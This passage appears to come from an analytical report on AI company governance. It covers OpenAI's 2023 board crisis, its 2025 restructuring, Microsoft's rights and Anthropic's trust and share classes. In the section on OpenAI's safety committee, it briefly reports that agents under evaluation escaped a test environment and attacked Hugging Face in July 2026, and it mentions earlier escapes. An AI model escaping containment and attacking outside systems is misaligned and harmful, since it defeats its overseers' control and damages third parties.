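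A company that gives up profit to stay clean is exposed to a takeover. Suppose its shares are worth $100 each and a bidder who plans to pollute offers $110. One shareholder would give up $30 a share to keep the company clean, so she would refuse if the choice were hers alone. But the company has thousands of shareholders, and the chance that her share decides the result is perhaps 1 in 10,000. Refusing costs her $10 and has an expected benefit to her of only 0.3 cents, so she sells. Others reason the same way, and the company goes to a bidder most of them did not want. Directors who foresee this start polluting first, to keep control. Hart and Zingales add that boards may put profit first even without a bidder, because they believe, often wrongly, that the law obliges them to maximise shareholder value.

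Their remedies take power away from ordinary shareholders, such as by giving founders extra votes or installing an entrenched board like that of a charitable foundation. OpenAI had such a board, and no bidder could have bought control from the nonprofit, so on the original theory OpenAI should have been fairly safe.

Roberto Tallarita, a law professor, was the first to apply the idea to AI companies, in the *Harvard Business Review* two weeks after Altman's return. In his version, the pressure comes from the need for very large cash investments, and he expected even inventive governance to struggle against it. He concluded that governments would have to impose controls like those on nuclear proliferation or biohazards.

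*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* instead traces the pressure to the people who do the work and supply the machines. A startup has little cash and banks are reluctant to lend to it, so it pays scarce researchers in equity. An employee paid only a salary would prefer a stable employer to a risky one, but equity gives her a reason to favor risk, because she gains a great deal if a gamble succeeds. This makes her a superstakeholder, with a shareholder's motives and the power to damage the company by leaving.

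Microsoft also had a financial stake in OpenAI and the power to halt its work. Its share price fell on the news of Altman's dismissal, and observers believe that much of its investment took the form of credits for its own cloud service. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would effectively stop if Microsoft cut off its servers. OpenAI had therefore protected itself against ordinary shareholders, who posed little threat, while giving a profit motive to people who could shut it down.

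The chapter presents its account of that week as speculation. The account does explain how a board with no shareholders to fear could lose so quickly, which the original theory can't. The logic of the takeover also applies surprisingly well. Microsoft in effect bid for OpenAI's employees instead of its shares. Once 600 colleagues had signed the letter, a researcher who would have preferred the nonprofit board to survive could do almost nothing to help it by refusing to sign.

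"Drift" suits the episode less well because it implies a slow change. According to the chapter, however, the change had already happened, and the board discovered its weakness only when it tried to use its power.

### Guardians who do too much

Fried and Reiter argue that boards like OpenAI's may do too much for their mission as well as too little. The usual worry is that they will do too little because they give in to investors, founders and staff, and Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen. They write about mission guardians, directors or trustees who may override investors for the sake of a stated mission. Investors can't dismiss these guardians, and nobody can design a bonus that rewards them for benefiting humanity. Fried and Reiter therefore fear "double trouble", in which guardians harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what they wanted.

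The only earlier case they know of is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it let the subsidiary keep a board on which 9 of the 11 directors chose their own successors. These directors looked after the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, while Unilever ran its operations and finances. The two sides kept their disputes private for about two decades. The directors say their objections stopped Unilever from closing a factory in Vermont in 2008.

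In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced, at its directors' insistence and over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the licence of the firm that made and sold its ice cream in Israel. The directors wanted to end sales in the West Bank, and Israeli law did not let a company refuse to sell there while selling in Israel. At least half a dozen American states told their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion around that time, although it had also reported disappointing results. A year later Unilever gave the Israeli firm permanent rights to the business, which allowed the West Bank sales to continue.

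Fried and Reiter argue that OpenAI's directors nearly wiped out the investors, and that the man the directors considered untrustworthy kept his job. Sutskever and Murati, whom the press described as among the more safety-minded leaders, later left to found competitors. Fried and Reiter think OpenAI may well be less safe as a result, and that ordinary directors, whom investors could replace, would probably have avoided both disasters.

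Two failures are very little evidence for a general claim. If each such company had only a 30% chance of failing this way, two out of two would still fail 9% of the time. At 95% confidence, the record is consistent with any failure rate above about 16%. The two companies also had these boards for a combined total of about 25 years before the open conflicts, mostly at Ben & Jerry's. That is roughly one collapse every 12 or 13 years, and Fried and Reiter give no comparable figure for ordinary boards, which also make disastrous decisions.

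The category is small partly because of how Fried and Reiter define it. They leave out Novo Nordisk and Hershey, where foundations or trusts control companies with outside investors, because those missions fit well with making money. They also leave out Bosch and Patagonia, which have no outside investors. These exclusions are reasonable because Fried and Reiter are studying severe conflict between mission and profit, but a sample chosen for such conflict will contain a lot of it. They concede that guardians might work well elsewhere, perhaps indefinitely.

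Neither case fits the label perfectly. Ben & Jerry's directors won some concessions when they sued, including Unilever's promise to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or on direct help for the farmers. OpenAI's investors were at risk that weekend, but three months later their company was worth far more than it had been the year before, so "endangered", a word that Fried and Reiter also use, describes their position more accurately than "harmed". Nobody knows whether the mission suffered, because that depends on what Altman, Sutskever and Murati would have done if the board had not dismissed Altman.

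Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected with one of the disputes. He and Reiter thank Larry Summers, who joined OpenAI's board after the dismissal, for comments.

Fried and Reiter's argument is stronger as a warning about how things can go wrong. The criticisms that OpenAI's board did too little and that it did too much may describe the same weakness. The board could dismiss the chief executive but struggled to find out what he was doing, so it had little influence until it used its most drastic power. Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will choose guardians in future unless investors can remove them, as they can at Anthropic. They think OpenAI's later restructuring left most of the risk in place.

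### What made the threat credible

In 2017 Musk told OpenAI's founders that their ability to leave was their greatest power. In 2023 the staff tested this by threatening to leave. An example with invented payoffs shows what they needed for the threat to work.

The board can reinstate Altman or refuse. If it refuses, the staff can stay or leave. Reinstatement is worth 100 to the staff. Staying after a refusal is worth 40, because the share sale has collapsed and they dislike the new management. The board values OpenAI at 30 if Altman returns, 50 if he is gone and the staff stay, and 0 if the staff leave.

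| Situation | Staff get if they stay | Staff get if they leave | If the board refuses, staff | Board gets by refusing | Board's better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No joint offer from another firm | 40 | 30 | stay | 50 | refuse |
| Another firm offers jobs but no compute | 40 | 35 | stay | 50 | refuse |
| Another firm offers jobs and compute | 40 | 60 | leave | 0 | reinstate |
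| Jobs and compute, but staff don't mind the new chief | 70 | 60 | stay | 50 | refuse |

Without an offer that includes compute, the board should not believe a threat by the staff to leave, because they would lose their equity and have nowhere to continue the same research together. Microsoft's offer makes the threat credible because it raises the staff's fallback, in the terms of Grossman and Hart's model. The last row shows that the offer has no effect if the staff are content to stay.

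The offer also changed what the board could gain by refusing to reinstate Altman. One director thought that destroying the company could serve the mission. Suppose the board valued a closed OpenAI, with its researchers scattered, at 35, more than the 30 it gets by taking Altman back. Even a mass resignation would then not persuade it to reinstate him. But once Microsoft had promised to hire everyone, closing OpenAI would no longer stop the work. The same people would continue it in the same data centres for a company with no nonprofit above it, so the board would gain nothing.

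The order of events fits this account. Microsoft and the investors pressed the board over the weekend, but on Sunday the board turned them down and appointed Shear. The board gave in the day after the staff letter. Investors' pressure alone had not yet been enough, although it might have worked eventually. A mass resignation by staff with nowhere to go would probably not have been enough either.

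The case supports both the labour account and the funder account, and gives little reason to prefer either, because staff, Microsoft and Thrive all wanted Altman back. We would need a case in which they disagreed to find out which was strongest. Microsoft's power came much more from its ability to employ 770 people and give them computers than from its 49% stake, which carried no vote and got it only a few minutes' notice of the dismissal.

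A supporter of the labour account could reply that Microsoft was as replaceable as Musk had been in 2017, because Google and Amazon also had data centres and wanted researchers. That may be true over a few months, but it is less likely over a weekend, since OpenAI's systems already ran on Microsoft's machines. If several companies could have taken Microsoft's place, that would also support the market-and-state account, because competition for researchers would have guaranteed the staff a good offer.

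### Loyalty, fear and distrust

The payoffs in the table can include things other than money. Some employees may have signed out of loyalty to Altman, or because the board had dismissed him without telling them why. Others seem to have signed to save OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he backed Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed. According to a trial report carried by Sarkari Forms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury she had feared her colleagues would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. She thought OpenAI was most likely to survive if Altman came back.

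Campbell's testimony fits poorly with the superstakeholder theory, because she signed for the sake of the mission and left OpenAI at the end of 2024, after it had disbanded two safety teams. Her testimony also shows how Microsoft's offer could influence people who did not want to accept it. If everyone else was about to go to Microsoft, bringing Altman back could seem safer even to someone who shared the board's concerns.

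Witnesses seldom tell a jury that they acted for money, and two people's testimony can't establish the motives of 700. With 91% of staff signing, the signers probably had mixed motives and felt a good deal of pressure from colleagues. It would help to know whether employees with little equity signed less often than those with a lot, but no such comparison is public.

Why the staff signed matters most to anyone hoping to prevent a repeat. If they signed because of their equity, a company could pay its staff differently. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests giving employees more shares when the company meets safety goals, or paying wages with money raised from bonds that the company need not repay if it keeps to its mission. The chapter also describes problems with both ideas. Safety is hard to measure, shares that vest after three years do little about dangers decades away, and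 few investors would buy the bonds. If staff signed out of loyalty or distrust, neither idea would have helped the board in 2023, but giving them a proper explanation on the first day might have. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified about the affair in 2026, and Courthouse News reported his testimony under the headline *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

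### More companies, and the same chief executive

The week's events probably had little effect on when AGI will arrive. WilmerHale concluded that the pace of development did not cause the dismissal, and in testimony in 2026 the former directors complained mainly about honesty and oversight. Press reports at the time did attribute the dismissal partly to Altman's haste in bringing products to market, and a successor might have released them more slowly. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have lost some time to the disruption and then continued with much the same work.

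If the board had held out, control could have become much more concentrated, because Microsoft would have owned both the data centres and, in practice, the research group, much as Google did with DeepMind. The settlement kept OpenAI separate, and the departures that followed added two companies to the field, Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence and Murati's Thinking Machines Lab. Inside OpenAI, however, Altman's position was stronger than before, because three of the four directors who had dismissed him had left the board and the new board knew that most of the staff had been ready to leave with him.

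## OpenAI's restructuring of 2025 and who gained what

Altman's dismissal and return set off OpenAI's effort to change its legal form, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The November 2023 settlement had kept the nonprofit in control and the cap on investors' profits in place. In September 2024, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, news broke that Altman planned to end the nonprofit's control and take billions of dollars in equity.

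OpenAI said it restructured because it needed money. In 2025 it wrote that its founders had not foreseen needing hundreds of billions of dollars of compute. Fortune reported that OpenAI's 2019 partnership with Microsoft had also restricted how it could raise capital, until the restructuring ended that restriction.

### The plan of December 2024 and its opponents

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a public benefit corporation that would run the whole business. The nonprofit would keep a minority of the shares and pay for charitable work in health care, education and science. State attorneys general supervise charities, so they too would have lost nearly all their oversight of the company, as Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out.

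Musk was already suing OpenAI. Former OpenAI employees signed an open letter from Not For Private Gain, a campaign run by lawyers and AI policy advocates, and a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI brought together more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups. The campaigners appealed to the two officials who could sue the nonprofit's directors, Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, and Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

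Jennings had opened a review on 9 October 2024, before OpenAI published its plan. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI dropped the plan and said the nonprofit would keep control of the new corporation. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chairman, Taylor (2025), also credits talks with the attorneys general for several changes. Both sides had reasons to give this account, since officials like to take credit and OpenAI would rather have yielded to a regulator than to Musk. The lawsuit and the campaigns surely added pressure, but nobody can measure how much.

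After the reversal, Not For Private Gain wrote again on 12 May to object. Three days later, OpenAI (2025) told Bonta that many of the legal arguments in a petition from opponents "collapse under a fair account of the facts".

### A deadline at New Year

OpenAI stood to lose as much as $10 billion if it did not convert by 31 December 2025, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem — and Microsoft just made it worse*. SoftBank, the Japanese group leading that year's $40 billion funding round, had made part of its money conditional on the conversion. Microsoft also had to consent, and it reached a provisional agreement with OpenAI only in September.

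OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October, nine weeks before the deadline. Ten billion dollars was only 2% of the company's value at the time, but OpenAI needed cash to pay for data centres.

The deadline probably helped the parties OpenAI had to bargain with. A lawsuit by either attorney general could easily have lasted past New Year, so OpenAI had a poor fallback if talks with the attorneys general failed. Microsoft could also have made OpenAI lose the money by delaying.

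### How the shares came out

The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group PBC. All shareholders hold ordinary shares with no profit cap. The percentages come from OpenAI's *Our structure*, and the value of the last group's stake is calculated from the other two.

| Holder | Before | Share at closing | Value at closing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Foundation | About 2% of the equity, plus all profits above the cap | 26% | $130 billion |
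| Microsoft | Reportedly about 49% of profits | 27% | $135 billion |
| Current and former employees, other investors | Capped claims on profits | 47% | About $235 billion |

The "before" figure for Microsoft comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*. The drop from 49% to 27% overstates what Microsoft gave up, because the first figure is a share of capped profits and the second is a share of equity. Without the dilution from OpenAI's recent funding rounds, its stake would have been 32.5%.

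The Foundation's 26% is well above the stake OpenAI first had in mind, reportedly worth about $30 billion, or between 9% and 19% of the company. Whether it was a fair price for the profits above the cap is much harder to say. Let C be the most that investors could ever have collected under the old caps, and V everything the company eventually pays out. The old structure would have given the nonprofit V − C once V exceeded C, and the new one gives it 0.26V. The two are equal when

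V − C = 0.26V, so V = C ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35C

Suppose the caps added up to $1 trillion, an invented figure.

| Total paid out | Nonprofit's part, old structure | Nonprofit's part, new structure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $0.5 trillion | $0 | $0.13 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

This leaves out the nonprofit's old 2% stake and any later dilution. The Foundation gave up most of its claim on the returns from an enormous success in exchange for a good share of the returns from a moderate one. That would be a sensible trade for most charities, but OpenAI's founders set this one up with an enormous success in mind.

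People who think AGI is likely to make OpenAI worth many trillions consider the price far too low. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, he compares the outcome to talking a mugger down from all your money to half of it. *Not For Private Gain* gives no figure because OpenAI has not disclosed the details of the caps.

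The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The price would have to grow about 17% a year from closing, and OpenAI would have to be valued above $5 trillion even if it issued no new shares. OpenAI has not said how many shares the Foundation could receive under the warrant. At the end of 2025 the Foundation's equity was worth about $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

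Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed over caution. As OpenAI describes the terms, the payout depends on the share price at the end of the 15 years, so delaying a model by six months in 2026 should matter little unless a rival gets far ahead. But the warrant pays nothing below the threshold, which makes risky bets more attractive to the Foundation than ordinary shares alone would.

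Altman reportedly took no equity. Employees gained because the returns on their shares are no longer capped. If *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* is right that equity turned employees against the old board, the restructuring has strengthened that motive.

### Microsoft's rights, and who may declare AGI

Before the deal, OpenAI alone could declare that it had reached AGI, and doing so would have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare AGI early. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) published in October, an independent expert panel must verify any such claim. Microsoft also keeps its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods last until 2030 or until the panel verifies AGI, whichever comes first.

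Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute, although OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In return for its support, Microsoft won the freedom to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it uses OpenAI's technology for this before anyone declares AGI, its models must stay under a limit on computing power that is far above what companies used to train leading models in 2025.

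Under the October agreement, OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft (reportedly about 20%) until the panel verified AGI. Under a later amendment announced by Microsoft, the payments continue through 2030 regardless of what OpenAI's technology can do, up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud company. OpenAI could once release itself from its largest backer by declaring AGI, but AGI now has little effect on what either company owes the other.

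The nonprofit also lost some of its control over AGI. OpenAI had promised to reserve AGI for the nonprofit to govern, and Microsoft's old rights excluded AGI, so the board could in principle have decided not to sell it at all. The board can still block an AGI system on safety grounds, but Microsoft now has a right to the technology.

### What the two states required

The memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) and Delaware's statement of no objection contain much the same conditions. The Foundation holds Class N shares, which give its board the sole power to appoint the company's directors. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell its main assets or weaken the rights of these shares.

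The Foundation can also remove directors, though both documents describe only its power to appoint them as exclusive. The company's charter also lets holders of two-thirds of the shares remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months. At closing, the other shareholders held 74% of the shares, so if the Foundation objected, holders of about 90% of those shares would have had to agree. They could have removed two of the seven directors in that period, and the Foundation would have picked the replacements. If the Foundation ever sold its ordinary shares, holders of two-thirds of the remaining shares could remove directors without its agreement.

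On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation to balance the two. But OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security", and on other matters, such as lobbying, directors can weigh profit against the mission.

In its Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to help it instead. The attorneys general had the company adopt the Charter as its guide to carrying out the mission. Not For Private Gain notes that the promise would bind the company legally only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it is not.

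California's conditions give the attorney general more information than veto power. OpenAI must give him 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control or to weaker Class N rights. He could then sue, but the memorandum does not require his consent. The Foundation's board may also give up all its Class N shares. The first condition is that OpenAI keep its headquarters in California, and the memorandum mentions thousands of jobs and the tax revenue they bring. Bonta's office had to supervise a charity whose departure would have hurt the state, which may have made him less willing to demand more.

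### Whether the committee has halted a release

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. Normally, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether to release the model, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

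Under the memorandum, the committee is to have "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. This could mean that the company can release nothing until the committee agrees, or only that the committee may step in when it objects. The difference matters for part-time directors who depend on the company for information, but the contract that defines the right is not public.

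No public record shows the committee permanently blocking a release. Its chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested a delay twice. He said its requests for more data before a final review had also held models back many other times, and that the company had not resisted. His testimony is the best evidence that the committee reviews models before release. He did not say which models it delayed or for how long, and some of the delays may have happened before the restructuring, since the committee already existed then.

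The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that when the deal closed, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because nobody had seen it impose its values on the company. Kolter's testimony weakens that claim only slightly, because a committee that the company never resists may have real authority or may ask only for delays the company can easily accept. A better test would be a delay that cost OpenAI a lot of money or let a competitor release first.

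The power to halt releases also does little against dangers that arise before release. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was still evaluating broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain (2026) could not establish whether the committee knew about earlier escapes, and found no sign that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The committee's remit does cover development as well as release, and OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the company's investigation of the attack.

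### Two boards with mostly the same people

At closing, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The eighth, Kolter, attended company meetings without a vote. A director who thinks the company is neglecting its mission must therefore persuade the Foundation's board to discipline a company board made up of nearly the same people. Directors on both boards must take yearly training in their separate duties, and the company's compliance officer gives part of it.

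Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the arrangement protects the mission better than the first plan would have, but expects directors who sit on both boards to find it hard not to be dazzled by the possible profits. OpenAI says the overlap avoids fragmented governance. The events of 2023 suggest that a separate board can be badly informed, although the directors then blamed Altman for this. In July 2026 OpenAI added two directors to both boards, each of whom runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

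Delaware and California had required the Foundation to add, within a year, another director who would sit only on its board. In September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI and who attends company meetings as a non-voting observer. His appointment meets Delaware's condition. California's wording refers to a "current" director of the nonprofit, so a strict reader could argue that someone already on the board in 2025 should have given up their seat on the company's board.

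Christiano also joined the safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he writes that there is a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He is therefore likely to want delays, but he still has to convince his colleagues.

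### Preparing to sell shares to the public

On the day the restructuring closed, Altman said OpenAI would probably need to go public to raise enough money for more powerful models. On 8 June 2026 OpenAI said it had confidentially submitted a registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share offerings. It announced the filing because it expected the news to leak, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed its own move towards a listing on 1 June. By September, OpenAI was expected to list in 2027 or sooner, according to press reports.

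In July 2026 two of the opponents, Orson Aguilar and Bracy of EyesOnOpenAI, called on the SEC to pause OpenAI's listing or attach conditions until the company disclosed the risks of its governance (*We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, 2026). They warned investors that the Foundation could sell its whole 26% stake and still choose the board through its Class N shares. They also wrote that Bonta's office had confirmed an ongoing investigation of OpenAI.

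The coalition's argument is close to Fried and Reiter's warning about mission guardians, but the coalition wants the Foundation to use its power. It is appealing to a regulator whose job is to protect investors from surprises. Full disclosure might help both the coalition and investors, but it might also lead investors to demand weaker Class N rights before they buy. The Foundation's board would then have to decide whether to agree.

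### Investors, officials and management

The restructuring doesn't show whether OpenAI's investors or its managers were stronger, because both wanted nearly the same thing. Altman was planning the change in 2024, before SoftBank set its condition, and OpenAI's managers accepted that condition when they took the money. Investors may have set the timetable, since the deal's closing date fits the New Year deadline and the September agreement with Microsoft. Microsoft was also able to demand something in return for its consent.

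The attorneys general have a better claim to have changed the result. OpenAI had announced a plan to end the nonprofit's control, but withdrew it after the two officials objected. No one else in these events so clearly made the company accept something it had tried to avoid. This supports the state half of the market-and-state account, but the officials' power came from charity law, so they could not have used it in the same way against a company that had never been a nonprofit.

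Compared with the December 2024 plan, the public kept a much larger stake and a safety committee with real legal powers. But the nonprofit lost its pre-2025 rights to manage the business directly, claim profits above the cap and govern AGI. Management obtained most of what it needed to raise money: shares with uncapped returns, freedom to choose cloud suppliers and a way to go public. It did not get rid of the nonprofit, but so far the nonprofit seems to have caused only a few delays. Overall, management probably got most of what it wanted, within limits set by the states.

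The conditions don't limit how fast OpenAI may train larger models, so they could affect timing mainly through the committee. The restructuring also made it easier to pay for those models, which probably brings AGI somewhat closer. Its effect on concentration is mixed. The number of serious contenders may rise, because Microsoft is now allowed to build AGI itself and OpenAI can rent computers from Microsoft's competitors. But if OpenAI builds AGI first, Microsoft will also have the right to use OpenAI's models through 2032.

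## Anthropic's trust, founders and public shareholders

Seven people who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. They made it a public benefit corporation with no nonprofit parent. In 2023 they added a trust, which has no claim on profits and now elects most of the directors. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus filed on 26 October, describes how the trust and the founders split the power to choose directors. Public investors get a minority of the votes.

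### Investors who got few votes

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who is on Gebru and Torres's list of backers, led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million, in 2021. Little is public about his shares' voting rights. The next big backer was the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that he kept FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, off the board and gave him non-voting shares. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and in 2024 its bankruptcy estate sold a roughly 8% stake in Anthropic to institutional buyers for at least $884 million, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. If those shares had carried votes, the estate could have sold those too.

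Venture investors did better and got one board seat. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), lists the seven seats as of early October 2026. Holders of ordinary shares had elected Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Holders of voting preferred shares, the kind investors usually buy in a private company, had elected Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital. The other four seats belonged to the trust.

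Amazon's commitments total up to $33 billion, some of it payable only if Anthropic reaches certain milestones. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud capacity (Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025)). None of these companies elects a director of its own.

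Amazon and Google hold Class N shares in Anthropic, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's close reading of the prospectus. These shares have the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but no general vote. If Amazon sells its Class N shares to an unrelated buyer, they generally turn into ordinary shares with one vote each. OpenAI's foundation also holds shares called Class N, but those carry the power to appoint directors.

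The funder account predicts that backers get to set terms, especially when a company is short of cash. Anthropic wasn't short of cash. By the end of June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. So many investors wanted to buy in that it could refuse them votes.

Amazon and Google have other sources of influence. They sell Anthropic much of its computing power, under contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars. They also have a large financial interest in its growth. Fortune reported, according to Augment, that roughly half of the two companies' recent AI profit gains came from marking up the value of their Anthropic stakes. Under the theory in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, these ties make them superstakeholders, whether or not they can vote.

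### One share for the trust and one for the founders

The prospectus sets out five classes of shares.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors | No |
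| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The percentages in the table cover only general votes. The trust takes no part in those, and it alone elects four directors, so its power can't be added to the founders' 50.1%.

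Suppose Class A shares make up 60% of the equity and Class N shares 40%. An investor whose Class A shares make up 6% of the equity would have a tenth of the Class A votes, and so just under 5% of the general vote. That investor could not win any vote the founders opposed, even with the support of every other shareholder.

The founders' 50.1% does not shrink when Anthropic issues new shares. The company's leaders had never had extra votes before the special share, as Weinberg and Pau (2026) noted in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* when they reported the plan in August. Before the listing, investors elected one director themselves, but the founders' votes now decide all three seats that the trust does not fill.

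The founders decide by majority vote how to use the special share, and each founder still with the company gets one vote (Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*). Dario Amodei therefore needs three of the other six to agree with him. Each of the seven also holds between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares, counting some options.

If the founders cannot reach a majority, the special share's votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Say one founder has left and the other six split three against three on a merger. If Class A shareholders favour the merger by 60 to 40, the special share's votes also divide 60 to 40, and the merger passes. Public investors can therefore decide a question on which the founders are evenly divided.

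The special share disappears once most of the founders have gone. The board will then divide into three groups of similar size whose members serve three-year terms, according to a Reuters report in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Shareholders could replace only about a third of the elected directors each year, which would slow a hostile takeover. The trust would keep its majority, and Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic from then on.

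### The trustees and what they hear in advance

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, when it closed the funding round led by Spark Capital. The trust's power to elect directors grew in stages as time passed and the company raised more money (Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*). It is a "purpose trust" under Delaware law, so its trustees manage it to achieve a stated aim rather than to benefit particular people (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). That aim, which the company shares, is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

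The design calls for five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms and elect their successors. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, has also joined. The founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called choosing five people for such a job "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

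A trust that elects its own members could drift in any direction, and shareholders would have no ordinary way to correct it. The founders' influence should fade as new trustees replace the old ones, unless the trustees keep choosing people like themselves. The trust agreement, which might contain further rules about selecting trustees, was still unpublished in early October. So was a voting agreement that may govern how the trust chooses some directors.

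The trustees receive advance notice of some major actions. The examples loops cites from the company's charter are transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the shares. Such notice would give the trustees time to act through their directors. But neither example covers the ordinary release of a new model to customers, which is the decision that matters most for timing.

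According to Popular AI, the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, but they can advise and choose directors. The board's safety and risk committee is better placed than the trustees to hear about a release beforehand. In October its members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust had put both on the board. Frazier found no explicit rule in the prospectus that a decision to release a dangerous model must go to the board. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, has a written power to halt a release.

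The trust also cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to work through its four directors, who could outvote the other three. If its directors refused, the trust would have to replace them first.

The trust lacked even that majority for part of 2026. Jay Kreps, whom it had appointed, left the board in May, and by early October the trust had still not filled his seat. That left three directors appointed by the trust and three others. Under the charter then in force, Amodei, as chief executive, normally broke ties, so his side would have won a vote that split along these lines.

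The *Wall Street Journal* reported shortly before the prospectus came out that the trust could also block important decisions (German version in Bilanz, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, 2026). The prospectus says that the trust's share has no vote on matters that go to shareholders generally. Both statements may be true if the trust can veto changes to its own share but not decisions about the business.

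### How shareholders could remove the trust's powers

In 2023 Anthropic said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, but it did not say how large. The AI governance researcher Zach Stein-Perlman complained about this in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. He reasoned that if Amazon, Google and a few others could reach the threshold together, the trust might be unable to do anything they disliked.

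The 85% figure that later circulated comes from an older version of the charter. A Longterm Wiki entry, which an AI model had checked against the charter, describes two routes from November 2025 for changing the trust. One depended on 75% of the voting ordinary shares that the founders held, and the other required 85% of the company's voting power.

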